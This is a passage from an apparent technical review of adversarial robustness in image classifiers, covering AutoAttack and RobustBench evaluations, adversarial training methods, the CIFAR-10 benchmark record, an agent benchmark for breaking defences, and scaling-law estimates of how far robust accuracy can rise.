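| Pang | 93.5 | 31.4 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 |
| Chan | 93.8 | 15.5 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 58.1 | 71.4 | 0.3 |

On Mądry's network, the three gradient attacks agree to within a percentage point, as expected if the gradients are informative. The cross-entropy attack hardly affects Atzmon's network, which is the overconfident one described above. Xiao's network keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a small change in the image makes the outputs jump. Its designers did this to spoil gradients, and the attack that doesn't use gradients does best against it.

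Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 networks from published papers and found lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported for 48 of them. The reduction was over 10 percentage points for 13 networks and over 30 points for 8. The largest was for an MNIST network, which fell from a claimed 64.25% to zero. For the one exception, AutoAttack's result was 0.03 points above the reported 52.81%, which the developers had obtained using an attack with 180 random starts that needed far more computation. Defences with random components did worse. Croce and Hein tested nine of these, averaging the gradient over 20 draws at each step, and measured robust accuracy more than 10 points below the claimed figure for seven, including one that fell from 47.6% to 9.9%.

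### Which models RobustBench admits

RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. The paper that introduced the ranking, *RobustBench*, sets three conditions for entry. The model's output must in general have non-zero gradients with respect to the image, the model must always give the same output for the same image, and it must not run an optimisation loop while classifying. These conditions exclude the main sources of shattered, random and vanishing gradients.

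Croce and colleagues acknowledge that randomness can improve robustness and that their conditions may bias the ranking. They set the conditions because no standard test works reliably on the excluded models, so each would need a slow, custom-made attack. They preferred leaving out some good defences to including bad ones with inflated scores.

Developers must also publish a paper and supply the trained model so that the maintainers can run AutoAttack on it. Without the model, an entry can appear only temporarily, marked as unverified. Anyone may submit a stronger attack on a listed model, and the ranking then shows the lower accuracy next to AutoAttack's. These submissions matter because developers could build defences that resist the four attacks in a fixed public test but may fail against others.

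AutoAttack can also overestimate the robustness of a model that meets all three conditions. On Xiao's network, whose developers had claimed 52.4% accuracy under attack, Square Attack lowered the accuracy by more than 10 points after the gradient attacks, a warning sign of masking. Croce and colleagues therefore ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, and the accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%. Since then, AutoAttack has issued a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks.

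RobustBench is still the most widely used benchmark for adversarial robustness, according to *VanillaBench* (2026), but its ranking includes no ordinary, undefended networks. The ranking shows each model's clean accuracy, but without undefended networks for comparison, readers cannot tell from it how much a defence has reduced that accuracy.

### Evaluation since AutoAttack

False claims of robustness have still been published despite better tools for testing them. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk given some four years after AutoAttack appeared, Carlini describes a defence from that year's IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top security conference. The defended classifier had 92% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but when he ran the developers' own attack on it, accuracy rose to nearly 100% on the images tested. An attack that makes a model more accurate is malfunctioning,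 but the paper included an argument for why this should happen. Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

His conclusion is discouraging because reviewers still accept such results even though the robustness of image classifiers is the best-studied problem in the field. But he also says he can tell in two days whether a defence for image classifiers works. So the field mostly lacks skilled evaluators who will spend two days on each of a very large number of papers, and software might eventually do this work.

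*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how close language models were to breaking defences themselves. AI agents were given the code of 75 defences and asked to write programs that break them. Twenty-four were published defences that had been rewritten for a course to be short and easy to analyse. The other 51 used the original research code or independent reimplementations. A defence counted as broken if the attack reduced its accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on clean inputs.

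| Model | Textbook defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 of 24 (75%) | 6 of 51 (given as 13%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 of 24 (54%) | 11 of 51 (given as 21%) |

The paper's main text and detailed results both give 6 of 51 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the real defences, but a figure caption gives 9. The gap between the two kinds of code is large with either number.

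Most of the failures on real code happened before the attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defences to run in a usable form and obtained gradients from 22. A one-step attack then worked on 13 and a full PGD attack on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that version did not contain. People have similar trouble with old research code. Carlini and colleagues started with 211 suitable papers and could get the defences from only 46 of them to run after a few hours' work on each.

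When a defence masked its gradients, the agents never correctly identified a remedy, and identifying one is the skill that separates an adaptive attack from a standard one. Both models are well behind the best of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what current agents could do.

### How far the measurements can be trusted

The best recent check on AutoAttack is *Adversarial Frontiers*, by Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026). They attacked 30 adversarially trained networks with a large pool of attacks that look for the smallest harmful change to each image. From the results, they plotted how each network's accuracy falls as the budget grows. They scored AutoAttack by comparing the total loss of accuracy it found, over all budgets, with the total from the pool's best results.

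For ℓ∞ changes, AutoAttack scored at least 98.29% on each of the 30 networks, so this standard test missed very little that the other attacks could find. Its lowest score for ℓ2 changes was 93.67%. New combinations of attacks matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of 13 held-out networks under ℓ∞, and on 12 of 13 under ℓ2. All the attacks in the pool rely on gradients, though, so they could all miss a weakness that gradients do not reveal, and AutoAttack's score would still be high.

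A more serious problem with testing at a single budget is that one network can be more robust than another at 8/255 and less robust at a larger budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 networks moved by at least five places in the ranking. A network's rank is therefore much less informative than its measured accuracy at a given budget.

Some researchers have recorded each step of an attack in the hope of learning more. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained two small networks on pictures of clothing with different budgets and recorded PGD attacks on 3,000 images for each. The loss rose in a similar way in both, and the gradients were similarly steady from step to step, although the networks differed substantially in robust accuracy. The number of steps before the label changed was a better guide to robustness. This is a small study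 by one researcher, but it supports the view that steady gradients do not show that a model is robust, even though erratic ones suggest that a measurement is wrong.

Robustness measurements at the standard perturbation budgets are now quite trustworthy for deterministic networks with usable gradients, which in practice are mostly adversarially trained ones. When Croce and colleagues compared attacks on the original CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, after years of attempts, the best attack beat the second-best by only 0.03 percentage points. A better attack could still lower the measured robustness of such networks, but a large reduction is unlikely.

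Robust accuracy is a less reliable measure for defences that discretise the image, add randomness, run a loop before answering or try to detect altered images. *AutoAdvExBench* counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that researchers have shown to be ineffective, and the developers of many of them had already tested adaptive attacks. A high robust accuracy for such a defence is weak evidence until skilled people who did not build it have attacked it and failed.

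## Adversarial training and the benchmark record since 2018

Adversarial training means altering images to fool a network while it learns, and training it to give the right answers on them. Nearly all the networks whose robustness scores have held up were trained this way, so the benchmark record since 2018 mostly shows progress in this one method.

### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss small on average over the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it small on average even after an attacker has changed each image as harmfully as the budget allows:

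min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here E is the average over labelled images (x, y), and δ is the attacker's change. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the defender's. The training program uses projected gradient descent (PGD) to approximate the inner maximum:

1. Take a batch of labelled images, typically one or two thousand.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on every image. The usual CIFAR-10 setting is ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.
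3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, using their original labels.
4. Adjust the weights to lower this loss.
5. Discard the attacked images and start again with a new batch.

Step 5 matters because step 4 changes the weights that the attack in step 2 targeted. If the program kept using the same attacked images, the network could learn to handle those particular patterns and remain vulnerable to new ones.

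A linear model, whose worst-case change has an exact formula, shows what adversarial training does to a learned function. Suppose that one input value is on average 0.01 above its neutral level in images for which the correct answer is "yes". If its weight w is positive, this clue adds 0.01w to the average score for those images, but an attacker with a budget of 0.031 can subtract 0.031w. Because the attacker can subtract more than the clue adds, adversarial training pushes its weight towards zero. Ordinary training would keep it, along with thousands of other faint but genuine clues. In this simple case, losing these clues makes the model more robust and also lowers its clean accuracy.

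Deep networks show the same trade-off. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reports results for ResNet-18, a small network, trained on CIFAR-10 in both ways. The figures are percentages of test images that the network classified correctly under a strong version of PGD.

| ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary training | Adversarial training at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean accuracy) | 94.4 | 84.6 |
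| 1/255 | 49.1 | 81.1 |
| 2/255 | 4.9 | 77.7 |
| 4/255 | 0.0 | 68.9 |
| 8/255 | 0.0 | 49.1 |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by almost ten percentage points but raised accuracy under attack, at the standard perturbation budget, from zero to about 50%.

### Why it costs about nine times as much

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a training iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. The multiple is less than eleven, despite the ten attack steps and one training step, because an attack step takes less compute than a training step.

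If one forward pass through the network takes 1 unit of compute, the backward pass in training takes about 2, because it computes gradients with respect to both the weights and each layer's inputs. An ordinary iteration therefore takes 3 units. An attack step doesn't need the gradients for the weights, so it takes about 2, and ten steps take 20. Training on the attacked image then takes another 3 units, and the most common recipe also trains on the original image, which takes 3 more. The total is 26 units, or 8.7 times the compute of an ordinary iteration.

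By the same count, a one-step attack would reduce the computation to less than three times that of ordinary training. Researchers have tried this repeatedly, but Amini and colleagues note that the resulting robustness does not generalise to more complex attacks. Multi-step training has remained standard.

### TRADES

The recipe that trains on both versions of an image is called TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019. It splits the loss in two:

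L(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) )

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. In the second, p(x) is the list of probabilities that the network gives to the classes, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one such list is from another, with zero meaning they are identical. β sets the weight of consistency under attack relative to accuracy on clean images. Bartoldson and colleagues used β = 5.

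Suppose a network with two classes assigns "frog" a probability of 90% on a photograph of a frog and 60% on the attacked version. The first term is −log 0.9, or 0.11. The divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.4), or 0.23, and multiplying it by β gives 1.13. Over nine-tenths of the loss therefore comes from the difference between the two predictions, even though the network classifies both images correctly.

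TRADES does not always do better than the original method. In a comparison by Amini and colleagues, ResNet-18 scored about two points lower with TRADES on both clean and robust accuracy, although they gave the second term a weight of only 0.6. The more lasting contribution of TRADES may be that its second term does not use the label y, so developers can apply that term to unlabelled images.

### Robust overfitting

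Adversarial training turned out to need extra images more than anything else. In 2020, Rice and colleagues described robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on unseen images peaks partway through adversarial training and then declines, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. In ordinary training, large networks usually don't lose accuracy on unseen images when training goes on too long. A simple remedy is to stop early. Amini and colleagues tested their small networks after every pass through the data and kept the version with the highest robust accuracy. They chose it using the test images, so the reported accuracy is slightly inflated.

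Stopping early avoids the decline but leaves a wide gap between accuracy on training images and on test images. Amini and colleagues measured the following accuracies for one leading CIFAR-10 network of 2023, using a single strong gradient attack for the figures under attack.

| | Training images | Test images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 99.2 | 93.3 | 5.9 |
| Accuracy under attack | 93.4 | 73.9 | 19.6 |

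This network had come close to solving the min-max problem on the training images. It had enough capacity to be robust on them, and PGD attacks were strong enough to train it to be. It fell short mainly in generalizing that robustness to new photographs, which helps explain the order in which later gains arrived.

### How researchers won each gain

The natural starting point is the original network by Mądry and colleagues, which scores 44.0% on AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255. In 2019, Carmon and colleagues used an ordinary network to label many additional photographs, then trained a network adversarially on these and CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Some of the automatic labels were wrong, but the extra variety improved robustness more than the errors reduced it.

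In 2020, Gowal and colleagues combined additional images with larger networks and weight averaging. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists the resulting network at 65.87%. Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the weights that plays no part in computing gradients. After each update, the copy moves a small part of the way towards the current weights (0.5% in Bartoldson and colleagues' settings), so it reflects roughly the last few hundred updates and smooths out their fluctuations. Developers deploy this copy after training.

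A year later, teams led by Rebuffi and Gowal replaced the additional photographs with images from generative models, which can produce as many as a developer wants. *Auto-ART* reports 66.10% for one of the networks trained this way. This secondary source mixes up some of its references, but the figure is consistent with the best result known in mid-2022, 66.6%.

Wang and colleagues made the next substantial gain in 2023, reaching 70.69% by using a better generator, a diffusion model. Researchers measure a generator's quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; a lower FID is better. Quality depends partly on how many steps the generator takes per image. Bartoldson and colleagues measured an FID of 35.5 for one diffusion model at five steps and 1.8 at twenty. Training sets of this period contained up to 50 million generated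 images.

Peng and colleagues changed the design of the network instead, and reached 71.07%. Bartoldson and colleagues went back to the plainer design, scaled up the training, and reached 73.71%. They trained a bigger network on 300 million different generated images, 6,000 times the number in CIFAR-10's training set, using over 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They chose the balance between network size and data from fitted scaling laws.

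For the last entry, MeanSparse, Amini and colleagues added a filter to Bartoldson and colleagues' network without training it further, and reported 75.28%.

In the following table, the last column gives the share of the previous row's errors under attack that each step removed.

| Year | Network | Main change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry | PGD in training | 87.1 | 44.0 | n/a |
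| 2020 | Gowal | Larger network, more images, weight averaging | 91.1 | 65.87 | 39% |
| 2021 | Gowal | Generated images | 88.7 | 66.10 | 1% |
| 2023 | Wang | Better generated images | 93.3 | 70.69 | 14% |
| 2023 | Peng | Network design | 93.3 | 71.07 | 1% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson | 300 million generated images, larger network | 93.7 | 73.71 | 9% |
| 2024 | MeanSparse | Filter added after training | 93.6 | 75.28 | 6% |

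From 2017 to 2024, robust accuracy rose by 31.3 points, or about 4.5 points a year. The share of images that models misclassified under attack fell from 56.0% to 24.7%, a 56% reduction. Some of this improvement came from better classification of ordinary photographs, but the gap between clean and robust accuracy, which is due to the attack alone, shrank by a similar proportion, from 43 points to 18.

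The benchmark record rose by about 7 points a year up to 2020, but by only 2.4 points a year from 2020 to 2024. Even if the later rate held, closing the remaining 18-point gap would take nearly eight years.

There is little sign that the second rate has continued. *VanillaBench*, which surveyed RobustBench in July 2026, found MeanSparse still in first place on CIFAR-10 and no entry there from later than 2024. Developers may have stopped submitting networks, and newer defences do exist. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) proposes another component that acts on a network's internal values, and reports a 4.99% improvement for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 against a group of standard attacks. But its experiments use much smaller networks than the record holders and do not challenge the record. For six years the leading score had always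 risen within a year or two, so the pause is some evidence that progress has slowed.

More training data and larger networks account for most of the rise in robust accuracy since 2017. Amini and colleagues adversarially trained the ResNet-18 in the first table in about six hours on a single processor, without any generated images. It reaches 49% against strong gradient attacks, 5 points above the network of Mądry and colleagues. Refinements to a network's components contribute less. When Amini and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with each of six activation functions (the simple non-linear steps between layers), robust accuracy varied only from 46.7% to 49.1%. The remaining 25 points or so up to the record came largely from larger networks and more images, which require much more computation.

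### How far to trust MeanSparse

The MeanSparse filter sits in front of each activation function. For each channel (a group of related values inside the network), Amini and colleagues compute the mean μ and the standard deviation σ over the training images. The filter then replaces any value a that lies close to the mean:

output = μ if |a − μ| ≤ ασ, and a otherwise

If μ is 0.20, σ is 0.50 and α is 0.2, every value from 0.10 to 0.30 becomes 0.20, so an attacker gains nothing by changing a value from 0.22 to 0.28. The rationale is that values near the mean are common and so carry little information about the class, yet an attacker can combine many small changes to them. If that is right, the filter should block these changes with little loss of accuracy, and clean accuracy did fall by only 0.05 points on the record network.

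But the filter also resembles a gradient-masking defence. Like rounding, it gives a constant output within the filtered range, so its gradient there is zero. At the edge of the range, the output jumps. In the same example, moving the input from 0.29 to 0.31 changes the output from 0.20 to 0.31, over five times the change in the input. An attacker who could find enough values near an edge would benefit from the filter.

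Amini and colleagues acknowledge that MeanSparse masks gradients, but defend it with two tests on ResNet-18. In the first, the filter with α at 0.2 raised accuracy from 57.4% to 60.3% against Square Attack, which uses no gradients, so the benefit does not come from gradient masking alone. The second test used an adaptive attack designed to use the filters' locations to fool the network without changing the values they would block. This attack reduced accuracy by about 0.3 points more than ordinary PGD with 50 steps, and left the filtered network at 53.6%, above the unfiltered network's 51.6%.

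The second test provides little evidence about the worst case, because a standard attack, the automatically tuned PGD from AutoAttack, had already reduced the same filtered network to a lower accuracy, 50.4%. A more direct attack would ignore the filter when computing gradients, as Athalye and colleagues did against rounding, but neither test did this. It should be easy here, because the network without its filter is an ordinary adversarially trained one with good gradients.

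Another experiment supports MeanSparse. When Amini and colleagues added the filter to a network without adversarial training, PGD still reduced its accuracy to almost zero at 4/255. A filter that worked only by blocking gradients would probably have made that network look robust too. Some of the improvement may well be real, but 75.28% is provisional. 73.71% is the safer figure for the record among deterministic networks with usable gradients, and the difference does not change the overall conclusion.

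### ImageNet and other benchmarks

Robust accuracy is lower on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, even though the usual ℓ∞ budget is half as large, at 4/255. Before MeanSparse, the best ImageNet network that Amini and colleagues found on RobustBench was Swin-L, a large vision transformer with 78.9% clean accuracy and 59.56% robust accuracy. Adding the MeanSparse filter raised robust accuracy to 62.12%, but the network still misclassified almost four in ten images under attack. The doubts about gradient masking also apply to this result.

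The RobustBench figure may not be the highest reported. In 2024, AdvXL extended adversarial training to very large networks and to web image collections far bigger than ImageNet. It used real photographs to address the shortage of varied images that robust overfitting had exposed, where the CIFAR-10 teams used generated ones. Only developers with a great deal of computing power can use this approach, because running the attack during training multiplies an already large amount of computation.

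Robust accuracy also depends on the dataset and the perturbation budget. CIFAR-100's photographs are the same size as CIFAR-10's but fall into 100 classes, and the best robust accuracy that Amini and colleagues obtained on them at 8/255 was 44.78%, about the same as Mądry's network on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, they reached 87.28%, only 8 points below the network's clean accuracy, but that budget is a weaker threat.

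### What robust networks give up

The most robust CIFAR-10 network classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, whereas *VanillaBench* lists the best ordinary networks at 99.5%. The robust network therefore makes about thirteen times as many mistakes on these images.

Part of this difference arises because the best ordinary classifiers use other architectures. *VanillaBench* therefore also compares each of its 186 robust networks with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture, where one exists. On average, the robust networks' clean accuracy was lower by 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. Only two of the robust networks did better than their ordinary counterparts, each by 0.4 points.

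These averages include many old networks, and the leading ones lose less accuracy. The robust network of Wang and colleagues is only 2 points behind the ordinary network that *VanillaBench* compares it with, which has a similar but smaller architecture. This gap probably understates the accuracy lost to robust training, because the robust network had tens of millions of generated images to learn from, while the ordinary one had CIFAR-10's 50,000 photographs.

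Since 2017, the field has improved on both parts of the equal-accuracy standard but has met neither. Robust accuracy is still 18 points below the same network's clean accuracy, which is itself 6 points below the best available.

### Progress compared with forecasts

In August 2021, the research group of Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts from the platform Hypermind of progress on four benchmarks: robust accuracy on CIFAR-10; MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams from school to professional level; and Something Something v2, a test of recognising actions in videos. Forecasters gave probability distributions for the best result on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The first year's results were as follows.

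| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 under attack | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Progress fell short of the forecast only on the robustness benchmark. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that capabilities were advancing quickly and safety properties slowly.

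The contest is modest evidence for that conclusion. The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, but the CIFAR-10 result fell inside, so it was only a mild disappointment. The 60 to 70 participants had little money at stake, around $20 each per question on average, and the platform limited how wide a distribution they could enter. Language models also attract far more investment than robust image classifiers, so the difference in progress reflects where effort went as much as how hard the problems are.

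Steinhardt's follow-up, *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* (2023), scored the forecasts for MATH and MMLU but not the later ones for robustness. Accuracy on MATH had by then risen to 69.6%. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 passed the 70.4% forecast for June 2022 when Wang and colleagues published their network in 2023. By this rough comparison, the forecasters were about a year too early, a much smaller error than the one they made about mathematics. Leading language models now score so high on MATH and MMLU that the benchmarks no longer distinguish between them, while the best CIFAR-10 network still gets about a quarter of attacked images wrong.

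## Whether more computation would close the gap

Larger networks and more training images have produced most of the gains so far, so developers might hope to close the rest of the gap by increasing both. This would work only if robust accuracy keeps rising with added computation and does not level off well below clean accuracy.

Researchers study such questions with scaling laws, which are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that relate a model's performance to its size, its training data or the computation that went into it. They count computation in FLOPs, each of which is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. In most scaling laws, some measure of error is proportional to 1/Cᵏ, where C is the computation and k is a constant. Halving the error takes ten times the computation if k is 0.3, and about a thousand times if k is 0.1. Developers of language models use these laws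 to plan training runs far larger than any they have tried.

### Small returns in 320 training runs

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, using more than ten thousand hours of processor time. They used four sizes of WideResNet, a common architecture for classifying images, with 36 to 266 million parameters (adjustable weights). They also varied the loss function, the activation function, the number of attack steps in training (from one to ten), the length of training, and whether a million generated images were added to CIFAR-10's own.

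The computation per run varied about a hundredfold. Debenedetti and colleagues divided this range into 19 bins, took the best AutoAttack result in each, and found that accuracy grew in proportion to C^0.01, where C is the computation. Because 10^0.01 is about 1.023, ten times the computation would raise an accuracy of 60% to only about 61.4%. Electricity use rose almost in proportion to the computation.

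They concluded that extra computation helps much less in adversarial training than in ordinary training. This is probably right, but they took the figures for ordinary training from earlier literature and did not train ordinary versions of the same networks. Their formula also fits loosely, accounting for about three-quarters of the variation in the best results. One of their training recipes, copied from Gowal and colleagues, reached 59.92%, while the original paper reported 63.58%. They checked their code and settings carefully but could not find the reason. This difference is larger than the gain the formula predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation.

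The exponent of 0.01 soon proved a poor guide to what other teams could achieve. That recipe's largest network needed roughly 4×10¹⁹ FLOPs. A few months later, Bartoldson and colleagues set the CIFAR-10 record with a network that needed about 35 times as much computation. The law of Debenedetti and colleagues would give about 62% for that amount, but the network scored 73.71%. The main difference was that it used 300 million generated images, from better generators, instead of one million. Debenedetti and colleagues had noticed that accuracy rose faster with computation when they added generated images. Their law therefore mostly describes what happens when computation grows but the supply of varied images does not.

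### A formula for size, data and image quality

Bartoldson and colleagues designed their experiments to separate these influences. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated images. The images came from seven generator settings, whose quality ranged from a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 1.65 for the best to 35.54 for the worst. The main analysis covers 233 combinations of network and training set. With few exceptions, a network trained on each image only once, so a larger training set meant new images.

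They then fitted the loss L on attacked test images with a formula that developers of language models already used:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the training set grow. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an infinitely large network and infinitely many images. For hypothetical images of perfect quality (an FID of zero), the fitted constants are A = 6.69, α = 0.24, B = 9.89, β = 0.23 and E = 0.48. For real generators, the formula multiplies E by (1 + FID)^0.16 and B by (1 + FID)^−0.28. With the best generator, E is therefore 0.56 and B is 7.5. Poorer images raise the irreducible loss, and adding more of them does not lower it.

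To convert loss into accuracy, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to their results:

robust accuracy = 125.75% − 74.96% × L

The record network, trained after the formula was fitted, had 366 million parameters and saw 500 million images, counting repeats. If the images were as good as the best generator's, the formula predicts a loss of 0.70, of which 0.06 comes from the network's limited size, 0.08 from the limited data, and 0.56 from the irreducible term. That loss converts to an accuracy of 73.6%, and AutoAttack measured 73.71%. The agreement is a little closer than it should be, because the line that converts loss to accuracy was fitted to an attack that takes less computation and usually gives accuracies about a point higher. The prediction is still a real success, because the network was larger than any in the fit and had five times as many training images.

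Further scaling yields so little because about four-fifths of the record network's predicted loss is irreducible with the generators of the time. A larger network or more images would reduce only the remaining fifth.

### The estimate of 10³⁰ FLOPs

The computation for a training run of this kind is about

C = 7,822 × N × D

For language models, the usual estimate is 6 × N × D, with D counted in fragments of text. Adversarial training accounts for a factor of nine in the difference. The other factor is about 145, because this kind of network applies each weight at many positions in the image. For the record network, the formula gives 1.4×10²¹ FLOPs.

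For any amount of computation, a developer can work out the best split between network size and data. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the two should grow at roughly the same rate, and that earlier teams had used networks that were too large for their training sets. With the same computation as the previous record holder, a network less than a third of its size reached 71.59%, up from the previous record of 70.69%. Even with the best split, though, ten times the computation removes only about 24% of the loss that scaling can remove.

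The following table gives the robust accuracy, in per cent, that results from putting the published constants into the formula.

| Computation (FLOPs) | Images from the best generator | Perfect images |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4×10²¹ (the record network) | 73.7 | 78.3 |
| 5×10²⁶ | 81.5 | 87.2 |
| 10³⁰ | 82.8 | 88.7 |
| Unlimited | 83.7 | 89.8 |

Bartoldson and colleagues therefore put the ceiling near 90%, which is also about where they put human performance. They estimated that matching humans would take roughly 10³⁰ FLOPs, even with an unlimited supply of perfect images. That much computation would take 25,000 of the leading AI processors of 2024 about 3,000 years. According to the formula, the best way to divide it between network size and training data would be to train a network of nearly 3 trillion parameters on about 45 trillion images, each 32 by 32 pixels.

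The largest training run with a published estimate is that of Grok 4, a language model from xAI. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computation in AI, estimates that it used about 5×10²⁶ FLOPs, one two-thousandth of 10³⁰. Grok 4 already held this position in September 2025, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). Developers seldom publish such figures, so newer models may well have used more. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training cost about $490 million, and 2,000 times that is nearly a trillion dollars.

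Computation on this scale may be available soon. The computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's estimate, and at that rate it would increase 2,000 times in less than five years. But nobody has a reason to use it to sort tiny photographs into ten classes. According to the table, a run as large as Grok 4's would reach 87.2% with perfect images, and 2,000 times more computation would add only 1.5 points.

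The figure of 10³⁰ is imprecise because the curve is so flat near its ceiling that a difference of one point in the target changes the necessary computation by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Taken literally, the formula levels off at 89.8%, below the human estimate of 90.46%. The figure of 10³⁰ is best read as meaning that the present recipe cannot reach human performance with any realistic amount of computation.

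### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The training runs used to fit the formula ranged from about 2×10¹⁷ to 2.5×10²⁰ FLOPs, a factor of roughly a thousand. The estimate of 10³⁰ FLOPs extends the formula by a further factor of four billion. The record network confirmed the formula at only about six times the computation of the largest fitted run. The pause in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 record suggests that nobody has published a test using much more computation than that.

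The ceiling depends on further extrapolations, including one to an FID of zero, which no image generator has reached. The best generator available to Bartoldson and colleagues had an FID of 1.65, and going from there to zero accounts for 6 of the 90 points. The formula also fitted poorly when they included the worst generator, so they fitted a more complicated one as well. Its irreducible loss is 0.52 instead of 0.48, which converts to a ceiling of about 87%.

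The conversion from loss to accuracy is also uncertain. A straight line fits the observed networks very well, but it would give an accuracy of 126% at a loss of zero, so the true relationship has to bend somewhere. The line reaches 100% at a loss of 0.34, not far below the irreducible loss of 0.48.

The last is the irreducible term, E, which Bartoldson and colleagues inferred from how the curves flattened over the range they could test. They did not observe a network that had stopped improving. Their abstract's claim that "perfect robustness is impossible" is therefore stronger than the scaling results alone can support, although their study of human performance separately supports it.

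The formula doesn't account for better algorithms, because it describes one architecture, one loss function and one ten-step training attack. Earlier changes to the training setup have made a large difference, and the returns that Debenedetti and colleagues measured were out of date within months. But a method that cut training compute tenfold would only reduce 10³⁰ to 10²⁹, without raising the ceiling. To get well past 90%, researchers would need a method that lowers E.

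The results may also be specific to WideResNets and CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues call for tests on other architectures, such as vision transformers, and on larger images. Other kinds of models may scale differently. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) found that in small language-model classifiers, the share of pretraining computation needed for defence falls as the model grows.

The formula is a good guide to what the 2024 recipe would achieve with perhaps ten or a hundred times more computation. It predicts robust accuracy several points above the record but well below clean accuracy. The ceiling is much less certain, and a better recipe could raise it, but the evidence gives no reason to expect that scaling the present recipe would close the gap.

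### Attacked images that no longer match their labels

If some robustness errors are irreducible, the cause might be the test rather than the networks. The benchmark assumes that changing an image's pixels by up to 8/255 never alters its correct label. This is nearly always true of random changes, but attackers choose theirs, and a CIFAR-10 photograph has so little detail that altering a few patches can make a horse look more like a dog.

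Bartoldson and colleagues checked this with the 2,629 test images that their record network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of these images, then the unaltered versions, and marked each answer as high or low confidence. GPT-4, then a leading model, also labelled the attacked versions.

The three people got about 64% of the attacked images right on average, which was about 25% lower than their average on the unaltered versions. GPT-4 got 44% right, and every participant's accuracy fell by at least 21%. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had produced a fairly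 clear picture of something else. The others were too unclear to recognise.

To estimate human accuracy on the whole test set, Bartoldson and colleagues added the people's average number of correct answers to the 7,371 attacked images that the network had classified correctly:

(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 = 90.46%

When they removed the invalid images, 9,273 remained, and both figures rose.

| | All attacked images | Valid images only |
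|---|---|---|
| Record network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People (estimated) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The calculation assumes that people would have correctly labelled the other 7,371 images, which they never saw. If they had got 1% of those wrong, the estimate would fall to 89.7%. The attack also targeted the network rather than the people, and only three people took part, all of them team members who already knew the dataset.

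The attack caused only some of the human errors. The network misclassified about 630 of the 2,629 images before they were altered, so the set contains many photographs that are hard to recognise. The three people mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered versions. Three or four points of the 9.5% estimated human error would therefore have arisen without an attack, and some of the 727 "invalid" images were probably poor pictures before the attack.

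Bartoldson and colleagues took the close match between the human estimate of 90.46% and the formula's ceiling of 89.8% as a sign that both were correct. The match is some evidence of this, but each figure could easily be wrong by several points, so agreement to within one point is partly luck.

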